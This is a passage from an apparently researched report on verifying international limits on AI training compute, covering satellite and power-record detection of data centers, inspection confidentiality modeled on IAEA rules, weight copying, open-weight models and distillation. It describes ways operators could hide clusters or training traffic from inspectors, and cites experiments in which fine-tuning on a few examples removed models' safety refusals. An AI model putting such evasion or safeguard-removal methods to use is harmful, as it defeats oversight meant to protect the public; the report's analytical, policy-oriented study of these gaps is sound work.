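Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily secret, since Epoch AI focuses on large sites, has looked mainly in the United States and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

The 46% is also a poor measure of how well satellites can find a hidden site, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports or other databases. It began looking in Madison County, Mississippi, after a newspaper reported that Amazon was building there, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. It has also found sites it didn't know about by chance, as when its researchers were looking for part of Prometheus and came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers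 nearby.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. The buildings can look too generic, clouds can block the view, and recent detailed images are expensive. FAS gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, especially if it had its own satellites, but it would still have to sort through the images.

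Satellites are more useful for checking claims about a known site. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations. Similarly, photographs taken from an airplane in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, although FAS reports that the company had permits for 15.

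Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At the Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. In other cases where a reference figure was available, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. They were this close partly because Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same data. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

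Errors grow when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. FAS reports a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, compared with a published figure of 300. Inspectors could use such estimates to check whether a site that declared 10,000 chips has 100,000, but not whether it has an extra thousand.

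### How detection changes with size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center can be before outside methods can no longer detect it, using a round figure of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The smallest sites matter less on their own, because even 1,000 chips would need nearly three years to finish the earlier example run.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What the outside of the site looks like |
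|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large campus with extensive power and cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A fairly small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

A 10-megawatt data center fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them.

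Their 10-megawatt limit relies heavily on one test of an automatic image classifier. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed four of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, the test included no buildings that operators had disguised, and Amazon already has standard buildings with no obvious external cooling that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

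False alarms would be a problem too. If a country had a million candidate buildings and a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms to check. IAEA inspectors made only 183 complementary access visits worldwide in 2018.

Electricity records could shorten the list, because a training site draws a large, steady load day and night. But so do many other customers, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories and the 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States, which have an average capacity of 75 megawatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent evidence, but some buildings would look suspicious in both. A refrigerated warehouse, for instance, has large cooling equipment and runs it all night.

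Even if the government let utilities share accurate records, those records would miss an operator that generated its own power. On-site generation is no longer unusual. Cleanview, a market-data firm, lists 59 data center projects that have it. Its researchers use air quality permits that often name the turbine models, but a secret site would probably have no public permit.

Other sensors can help once inspectors suspect a particular site. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which could show whether a supposedly empty building is warm. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from pumps and fans, even those underground, but someone has to install the sensors nearby, and the operator can dampen the vibrations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers heat, sound and visual surveillance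 for finding clusters on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build a seabed cluster large enough to train a leading model.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are actively concealed. Counting chips, rather than looking for buildings, gives the best upper limit on hidden capacity. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If all of these matched the chips in the earlier example and worked together at the same efficiency, they would finish the run in a day. This limit would give inspectors little reassurance without a much better chip registry.

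### Evidence from people

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements, because they want methods that work even against a state determined to hide a violation. They place more weight on three ways of learning from people, all of which could reveal a secret data center as well as false records at a known one.

Whistleblower programs would let employees report violations confidentially and could reward them for it. Baker and colleagues propose limiting these programs to narrowly defined, non-public reports so that employees do not reveal unrelated secrets.

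Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but a small, loyal team may stay silent. If 200 people know about a site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. A government could lower the chance further by choosing staff it trusts and threatening those who talk. The workers who install the power cables may not know what the building is for.

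Inspectors could also interview staff at declared companies. They might ask several engineers separately where a model was trained, or where colleagues who left the project now work, and look for conflicting answers. Practiced liars might still deceive them. Baker and colleagues think better lie-detection technology might help, but governments could abuse it.

National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other country's consent, so they are useful when its government refuses to cooperate. Outsiders find the results hard to check, partly because the agency's own government may refuse to explain how it knows something if the explanation would expose a source.

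An inspectorate can deal with part of this problem by treating intelligence as a reason to look rather than as proof. Israel publicly named the warehouse in Turquzabad, but the IAEA based its finding of uranium there on its own samples. Inspectors could likewise use a tip about a secret data center to find the site, then count the chips themselves.

### Clusters inside ordinary data centers

An operator could hide undeclared chips in a known data center instead of a secret building. China had 633 large and hyperscale data centers in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). If one of them contained a hidden cluster and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have to visit about 600 to have a 95% chance of reaching it.

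Satellite images would be little help, because these buildings already have substations, generators and cooling. Inspectors could notice an extra 17 megawatts at a 100-megawatt site if they knew how much power the declared equipment should use. But the operator could remove ordinary servers to make room, leaving the site's total power use unchanged.

Even an honest owner of a shared data center could give inspectors an incomplete declaration, because the owner may know how much power a tenant uses but not what is in its locked racks. Lawfare reports that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same data centers. Inspectors would need information from tenants as well, along with each tenant's power bills.

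### Many small sites and distant training

An operator could also split its chips among buildings too small to stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. It recommends tracking the chips and their supply chain rather than relying on searches for secret data centers.

Dividing a cluster makes each part harder to find but creates more parts. Suppose 10,000 chips are split evenly among 100 containers, and inspectors have an independent 3% chance of finding each container. They would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, or 63% if the chance per container were 1%. Finding one container might lead inspectors to the rest through delivery records, staff or network connections, but it would not show that a large training run had taken place, and the 100 chips inside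 could do very little of such a run on their own.

The sites also have to exchange model weights during training. Exchanging all 800 gigabytes of the example model's weights once takes 64 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step took ten seconds and the sites exchanged weights after every step, the chips would be idle most of the time.

Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before combining the results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the 64-second delay would follow 83 minutes of computing and add about 1.3% to the training time, although the model might learn less from each step. The average traffic would be about 1.3 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a business data center. Inspectors watching the outside connections would have trouble recognizing the training traffic, especially if the operator encrypted it.

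Memory sets a rough lower limit on the size of each site. If the example model's full training state takes 5 terabytes, a site needs at least 63 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it. An operator could use fewer chips by moving some of the data to ordinary memory or splitting the model between sites, but both would slow the training.

Public evidence on the scale of distributed training is uneven. In 2023, Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several of its data centers, which were connected by fast private links. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. By the six-FLOP rule, that run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of the example run.

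Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post that relays Chinese media reports, makes a more ambitious claim. A Chinese network activated in December 2025 reportedly links computing centers in 40 cities and reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. If that held for a large training run, a 100-day job would take about 102 days. But the claim comes from the project's own side, and the efficiency figure does not show how large a run the network has completed.

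Google's example shows that a large training run can use more than one building, so inspectors should not dismiss a site just because it could not finish a run alone. But these examples don't establish that someone could secretly train a leading model on small sites connected over the public internet.

### What inspectors could settle on arrival

If the agreement lets inspectors enter the building, they could determine within hours whether it contains AI chips. A cryptocurrency mine uses specialized machines that cannot train AI models, and a cold-storage warehouse is easy to recognize from the inside. Entry should therefore be enough to rule out most false alarms from satellites and power records.

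A large ordinary data center would take longer. If it had 2,000 racks and 313 of them held the hidden cluster, inspectors who opened 18 racks at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with AI chips. They could improve their odds by checking the electrical panels first, since a rack with four H100 servers draws about 40 kilowatts, several times as much as a typical rack of ordinary servers.

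Once inspectors found AI chips, they could count them, compare their serial numbers with the registry and trace the cables between them. The cabling matters because ten thousand chips on one fast network could work on a single training run, while the same number in separate groups of eight would be much less suitable for one. Inspectors could also check the outside connections to see whether the site could exchange data with others, and the power and cooling equipment to see whether it could support more chips than were present.

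If the operator had moved the chips before the visit, inspectors might find an empty hall with 20 megawatts of electrical and cooling capacity. That would justify more questions and a search of delivery records, but it would not prove that anyone had trained a model there.

Finding undeclared chips would not prove a breach unless the agreement made failing to declare them a breach in itself. Otherwise, the operator could say it had been using the chips to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would then have to look for evidence of past work in a building where they had installed no meters and collected no records.

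## Protecting secrets during an inspection

Even an operator that follows every rule has good reasons to keep inspectors away from its machines. The records and measurements that could expose an undeclared run also contain trade secrets, customers' data and sometimes military work. The Additional Protocol addresses similar worries among owners of commercial nuclear plants by limiting what inspectors see and obliging the IAEA to keep what they learn confidential.

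### Managed access and confidentiality

Article 7, as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, lets a state ask for managed access to stop the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to comply with rules on safety and on guarding nuclear material, or to keep a company's trade secrets and other sensitive business information private. A state could invoke the first and third grounds for the same enrichment company's centrifuge, since its design would be useful to both a weapons program and a competitor.

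The limits a state places on access under Article 7 may not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or to resolve a question about the state's declaration. A state can therefore cover a control panel, but not if that stops inspectors from finding out what the room is for. Article 7 does not say who decides when a limit goes too far, so inspectors and officials have to agree on that, either beforehand or when the inspectors arrive.

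A state may say in its declaration where it expects to ask for managed access. An AI agreement could require this, so that an operator could not wait until inspectors reached a particular hall to claim that it contained trade secrets.

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol covers secrets that inspectors learn despite efforts to shield them. The IAEA must have rules for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for dealing with breaches. Its Board must approve these and review them periodically. Before the Protocol, the agency's safeguards document of the 1960s forbade staff to disclose industrial secrets, except to the Director General and to colleagues who needed them for their work.

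### How the US rules work for private companies

The Protocol binds governments, but companies own many of the sites inspectors may visit. The United States passed an implementing act in 2006. The detailed rules for most private sites are in eCFR's *Complementary Access* (2008), part of the online edition of US federal regulations.

When the IAEA asks for access, the Bureau of Industry and Security sends the company a written notice. The company has four hours to consent, and if it doesn't, the bureau seeks a warrant. Before the visit, the company may brief the inspectors for up to an hour on safety rules and the site's layout.

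A US government host team stays with the inspectors throughout, and its leader decides whether each request to see an area or an object fits the Protocol. The team may cover equipment and remove sensitive papers from offices. If this prevents the inspectors from achieving their aims, the team must make every reasonable effort to find another way to achieve them. Inspectors need the team's consent to take away any document, photograph or sample. The team cannot include staff from the agencies that enforce environmental, mine-safety and workplace-safety law, so companies have less reason to fear that a nuclear inspection will lead to a fine for an unrelated violation.

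Some records are normally closed to inspectors:

- financial data, except production data
- sales and marketing data, except shipment data
- prices, personnel files and patent data
- records kept to comply with environmental and workplace-safety rules
- research data, unless the company reported them in its declaration

The host team's leader can open these records if that is appropriate and necessary for the purpose of the visit.

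The rules also protect activities of "direct national security significance", which Article 7 does not list as a reason for protection. The United States can exclude these activities because nuclear-weapon states negotiate their own versions of the Protocol. China can too, and both countries would probably want the same exclusion in an agreement on AI.

Environmental sampling, the technique that found uranium in Turquzabad, is subject to a further safeguard at American companies. The bureau will not seek access for it until the President has decided to permit it and reported that decision to Congress.

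### What the same exclusions would leave in a data center

Nobody has written such rules for AI, but applying the American ones to a data center would probably give something like this:

| What inspectors might ask for | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| To see the racks and count the chips | Yes, with some equipment covered |
| Delivery records for chips | Yes, as shipment data |
| Logs of declared training runs | Yes, because they support the declaration |
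| Logs of other experiments | No, as research data |
| Customers' contracts and invoices | No, as sales, pricing or financial data |
| Names of engineers to interview | No, as personnel data |
| Power measurements | Only if the government had agreed to the method |
| Anything about military workloads | No |

Inspectors could check the chip inventory fairly well under these rules, but they would have trouble finding an undeclared run. An operator hiding a run would not have reported it on any form, so the run's logs would count as closed research data. The host team's leader could open them, but works for the government under inspection.

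Lawful research would also leave a large gap in what inspectors can verify. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips uses 30% of them for experiments too small to declare. If inspectors can't see records of that work, they have to take the company's word for how it uses 30,000 chips, which could finish the run in the earlier example in 33 days.

A better rule would protect the content of an experiment but let inspectors see how many chips it used and for how long, which is what they need for compute accounting. They could check a sample of jobs without learning what the researchers were trying to find out.

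Companies might resist even this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. That would spare most companies, but the largest clusters are also likely to hold the most valuable models.

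### What an operator has to protect

The weights are the most valuable secret. A spy who copies a model's weights has the finished product, while one who copies the drawings of a centrifuge still has to build thousands of centrifuges, find uranium and run the plant, which can take years. The example model's 800 gigabytes fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and two servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte chips, have enough memory to run it. The owner can never get the stolen copy back, though it loses value as better models appear.

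Confidentiality rules like the IAEA's are a weak defense against a leak of model weights, because they depend on staff discipline and on penalties after a breach. Data center inspectors should therefore never hold the weights in a form they could take with them.

Training code is hard to protect because an inspector can remember what it reveals. A short description of how a laboratory prepares its data or keeps a large training run stable could save a competitor months of experiments, and an inspector could learn it from a screen without copying anything. An inspection could also expose customers' data, and an operator can't consent on behalf of the hospitals and banks whose files are on its servers. If a data center runs military workloads, their schedule may be secret as well as their content.

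Inspectors would also learn how to attack the site. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes how a technician or tenant with regular access to a shared data center could hide a surveillance device near a server, or replace a component with one altered to send information elsewhere. An inspector who brings instruments into the server hall has a similar opportunity. The operator would want to take the instruments apart before letting them in, and the inspector would then worry that the operator had tampered with them.

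### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Access that reveals whether a state is complying can also reveal how to defeat it. They model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the first state keeps its promise if

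[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, G is what the cheater gains once it is armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheater could lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. With invented values of 10% for λ, 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, monitoring has to expose at least 44% of the efforts that have not yet succeeded in each period.

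Monitoring also has an upper limit. If it reveals too much, the other state may do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the deal. Suppose the inspected state would be safe with any monitoring up to the level that exposes 60% of efforts to cheat. The two states could then agree on any level between 44% and 60%. If the safe limit is 30%, no level satisfies both states. Coe and Vaynman show that without such a limit, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

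Inspection and secrecy conflict more when a weapon resembles civilian equipment or a state can produce it quickly, because inspectors then have to look more closely and more often. The conflict is also worse when other secrets are kept in the same place. Both conditions apply to AI training. The same chips do lawful and unlawful work, a large cluster can finish a training run in ten days, and the model weights and customers' files are in the same racks as the evidence.

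After the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty, and the inspections never reassured the outside world before the 2003 invasion. A data center operator that refuses to open a server hall may likewise be protecting a lawful secret, and inspectors would have trouble telling whether it was hiding a violation.

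The trade-off does not rule out inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the START I nuclear arms treaty involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that states that expect deception may take a calculated risk on intensive verification because a change of leader or social unrest has created uncertainty.

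The model also assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never wrongly flags an honest state. That assumption matters for AI because the power-based detectors described earlier do raise false alarms, and each one would give inspectors a reason to ask for more access.

### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban ran into this conflict. Khrushchev often maintained that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In a July 1962 cable that the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces, the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles. Thompson thought Khrushchev's wish to hide his "relative weakness" was probably more important. An AI laboratory that had fallen behind its rivals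 might fear inspectors for the same reason.

The numbers came partly from a misunderstanding. Soviet officials believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections in two informal conversations without an interpreter. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The United States later lowered its demand to seven. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963) records the American delegate's explanation, on March 13, 1963, of what one inspection would involve.

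Each inspection would have covered an ellipse of up to 500 square kilometers around a suspicious tremor. Fourteen American and British technical experts, along with experts from countries outside the two military alliances, would have searched it from the ground and from low-flying aircraft. Seven inspections a year would have opened at most 3,500 square kilometers to inspectors, or about 0.016% of the Soviet Union. But the United States would have chosen which tremors to inspect, and a tremor near a missile base would have given it a reason to go there.

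In the same record, Romania's delegate objected, quoting American officials who admitted that earlier demands had relied on badly exaggerated earthquake counts. In April, the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* said that Britain and the United States had offered to spread a fixed number of inspections, believed to be 30, over seven years, an average of just over four a year. In July, Khrushchev withdrew even his original offer.

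Daley expects a similar dispute over computing, with an added difficulty. To check a declared run, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, networks, utilization and traffic. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national-security work. Even a series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Better analysis software would extract more from the same data, including data the monitor stored years earlier.

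He describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to share less, so the other side is less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better detector could therefore make agreement harder. This is a forecast, but every step except the last happened in some form in the test-ban talks.

### Technical ways to reveal less

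Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and let the inspected side check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He thinks nobody has yet shown that this can be done against a determined state, though researchers have several partial solutions.

The jointly trusted cluster used for re-execution would be a sealed facility that takes in the operator's files and releases only a pass or a fail. But because it would receive weights from several companies, it would be the most attractive target for theft in the system.

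A second approach puts the check next to the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that compares the chip's memory with the declared workload, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could report only whether the two match. The paper estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

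A device that gives one yes-or-no answer an hour reports 8,760 bits a year, while the example model's weights take up 6.4 trillion bits. The official reports are therefore too small to contain the weights, although a badly designed device might leak them in some other way.

Cryptographic commitments, such as the fingerprints of logs and network traffic described earlier, let the operator keep its data until inspectors ask for a particular piece. The operator should add a long random number to each record before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone who knows the format could guess short records, such as "hall 3, 10,000 chips, training", and check each guess against the fingerprint. Commitments only postpone the secrecy problem. In the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, a secure facility must still receive the selected data, which requires something like the trusted cluster.

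Cryptographic proofs known as zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let an operator convince an inspector that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it. These proofs take far more computation than the work they check, so researchers are looking for more efficient versions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that requires less computation from the operator, but it reveals some values from inside the model and so is not zero-knowledge. An operator might accept that disclosure for a public model, but probably not for its best unreleased one.

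| Method | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Host teams, covered equipment, confidentiality rules | In use for nuclear inspections | A version for data centers |
| Confidential computing, which shields a job from the machine's owner | Built into some Nvidia chips | Confidence that it can resist a hostile state |
| Jointly trusted cluster | Designs | A facility that both governments accept |
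| Verdict-only device on the chip | Designs | A tested product |
| Cryptographic commitments | Standard software for fingerprinting files | The complete traffic gateway |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research software for smaller computations | A practical version for large training runs |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concluded that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme it outlines, they would build special verification hardware and install it in the data centers. A first agreement signed sooner would have to rely mostly on the methods in the table's first row.

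### Keeping AI data centers apart from military sites

Governments could also keep fewer secrets near the sites that inspectors visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that countries not put inspected data centers in the same place as sensitive military facilities. It rates this as highly feasible and estimates that it would take one to two years. The measure needs no new technology, and it addresses the fear that inspectors will use a visit to study a military base.

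A data center's distance from a military base does not protect secrets if military and civilian work run on the same chips. A government would have to move the military work to separate servers, preferably in another building. It might also reject this approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that treating AI data centers as military facilities might be preferable in some agreements because of the threats these centers could pose. Inspectors would then face access limits like those governments set for weapons sites.

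Separation also creates sites that inspectors can't enter, where a government could do undeclared training. Because several small sites can share a training run, an agreement would have to limit the total number of chips across all exempt sites rather than the number at each one.

The American proposal of 1963 let the host exclude a sensitive defense installation from an inspection if it explained why in a report. The other side could then inspect the rest of the area, or cancel without using up one of its seven inspections. It could also leave the treaty if the host abused the exclusion.

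A data-center agreement could copy this rule and add a power measurement. If a government closed one hall, inspectors could still meter the cable that supplies it, as they would at an undeclared building. If the hall drew too little power for a large training run, the government could keep its contents secret. If it drew 20 megawatts, the government would have to offer other evidence of what the chips inside were doing.

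## What inspection misses because the output is information

Inspectors could locate every AI chip, confirm every declared training run and find no unexplained computation. They would still not know how many copies of a finished model exist, who holds them or what people are doing with them.

### Why a balance finds missing plutonium but not a copied file

Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that moving material does not change the total amount. If the accounts for a store show 90 kilograms of plutonium and someone has secretly taken 8, inspectors will find only 82. Reactors complicate this because they turn some uranium into plutonium and use up some of both, but operators can calculate these changes and enter them in the accounts.

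Suppose an employee copies a model's weights from a server to another site. The server still holds the complete file, with the same cryptographic fingerprint. Inspectors who compare the file with the declaration will find that it matches.

An inventory can reveal a diversion only if the diversion changes something the inventory measures, and copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A more accurate scale reduces the amount of plutonium that can disappear unnoticed, but even a perfect check of the original file cannot reveal copies elsewhere.

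Like plutonium, a chip that has been moved to another building is missing from the first. Its working time is also limited, because it can't spend the same hour at full speed on both a secret job and a declared one. Compute accounting depends on these limits. But training a model uses a great deal of chip time, while copying its weights uses almost none, so inspectors have their best chance before and during training.

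Inspectors might still observe the copying, as network traffic or as a hard drive leaving the building. If they miss it, they can't detect it with a later count, whereas a store that lost 8 kilograms of plutonium will still be 8 kilograms short ten years later.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Some recent models are much larger than the 400-billion-weight example. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) links to an entry that lists Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion. The table assumes two bytes per weight and a connection running at full speed.

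| Model | File size | Time at 100 gigabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 400 billion weights | 0.8 terabytes | 1 minute | 1.8 hours |
| Ergo, 1.1 trillion | 2.2 terabytes | 3 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 5.6 terabytes | 7.5 minutes | 12.4 hours |

Many offices have the slower connection, and it could still export the largest of these models overnight. The file would fit on a single large hard drive. Storing each weight in four bits, which usually lowers the model's quality slightly, would reduce the file to 1.4 terabytes.

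### Models that anyone can download

The developers of Kimi K3 and Ergo published the models' weights, so nobody has to steal them. Such models are called open-weight, while a closed model stays on its owner's servers and customers only send it requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Free software lets people run compressed versions of some of them on their own computers. Inspectors at the data center that trained an open-weight model could confirm how it was made, but its owner could no longer tell them who was using it.

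How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3.

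Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose data is not public. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

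Under Daley's rule, each government would learn when the other side started a large training run. These figures suggest that within three to ten months of a closed model's release, people anywhere could download a model of similar measured ability. The developers of large open-weight models also need big training runs, so inspectors could know about those runs in advance. Inspectors could also verify a ban on publishing weights fairly easily, since anyone can see published weights, but the ban wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

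### Changing a model with very little computation

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can change how a model behaves within hours after inspectors have confirmed and tested it. Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo this. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They removed safeguards from both an open-weight model and a closed one, which they fine-tuned through the service that OpenAI sells to customers. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to remove such safeguards.

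No power meter would detect a training run this small. At six FLOP per weight per token, one pass over ten examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP for the 400-billion-weight example model. One chip could do that arithmetic in one minute, although the model needs more than one chip to fit in memory.

The experiment removed refusals from models that already had the underlying knowledge. It did not teach them difficult new skills, which would normally take more data and computation. But a government that relied on a safety test would be relying on the model's refusals, which are the easiest behavior to change.

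Fine-tuning also complicates the threshold. To stop an operator from splitting a long run into short ones, an agreement would have to count earlier computation toward the total. Applied strictly, that rule would require developers to declare every small adjustment to a large model. An agreement could exempt additions below, say, 1% of the original computation. For the example model, the exemption would cover up to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 15 million times what the ten examples need.

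Gomes describes a similar gap in European law. The EU's guidelines put duties on someone who modifies a general-purpose model only if the modification is significant, and the most dangerous modifications take too little computation to qualify.

### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also acquire some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many requests, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly.

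In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread millions of requests over several cloud services and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies say that distillation has made it significantly quicker and cheaper for these companies to train leading models. The US government is competing with China over AI, so its account of how much the companies gained deserves some caution.

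Suppose a company collects five billion tokens of answers. At four bytes per token, the answers take up 20 gigabytes, a fortieth the size of the example model's weights. Training that model on them once would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.03% of its original training run.

Neither the American nor the Chinese data center would have broken Daley's rule. Inspectors at the American site would see chips answering customers. Traffic fingerprinting would record the answers as they left, but the operator could truthfully explain every one. Inspectors at the Chinese site would see a small training run that nobody had to declare.

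Distillation is limited because the company's own model first needs general training, which takes far more computation than learning from the answers. AI companies can also look for suspicious customers and block them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as these defenses improve. The companies that sell access are better placed than an inspectorate to screen customers, because they can see who is asking and what for.

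### Reaching the same ability with less computation

Better training methods gradually reduce the number of chips an operator needs, so inspectors have to look for smaller clusters. The clearest figures are for the price of running models. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which explains only a factor of two over that period. The rest must have come from other causes, such as smaller models, better software and price competition.

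Training costs don't have to fall at the same rate, and Gomes notes that the most dramatic reductions have been in running finished models. If the computation needed to train a model of fixed ability halves every *h* years, then after *t* years it is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h)

The table applies two illustrative halving times to the earlier example, in which 10,000 chips finish a run in 100 days. It assumes the chips themselves do not improve.

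| Years from now | Chips needed if computation halves every year | Chips needed if it halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 440 |

In either column, today's example run would shrink within about three years to a size that satellites are unlikely to pick out. It would drop below a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in less than three months.

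Leading developers have meanwhile used their better methods to train more capable models rather than to use fewer chips. Ansari reports that the computation in leading training runs has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold would therefore continue to cover the newest models, while the computation needed for older abilities fell below it.

This creates pressure to move the threshold in both directions. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because so many models will otherwise exceed it. A government worried about one particular ability, such as help with designing a virus, would want to lower the threshold every year, and it would soon cover ordinary research groups. Daley's rule has less of this problem because it is meant to warn of the largest runs, not to prevent anyone from gaining a particular ability.

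### What a permitted job is for, and what a model can do

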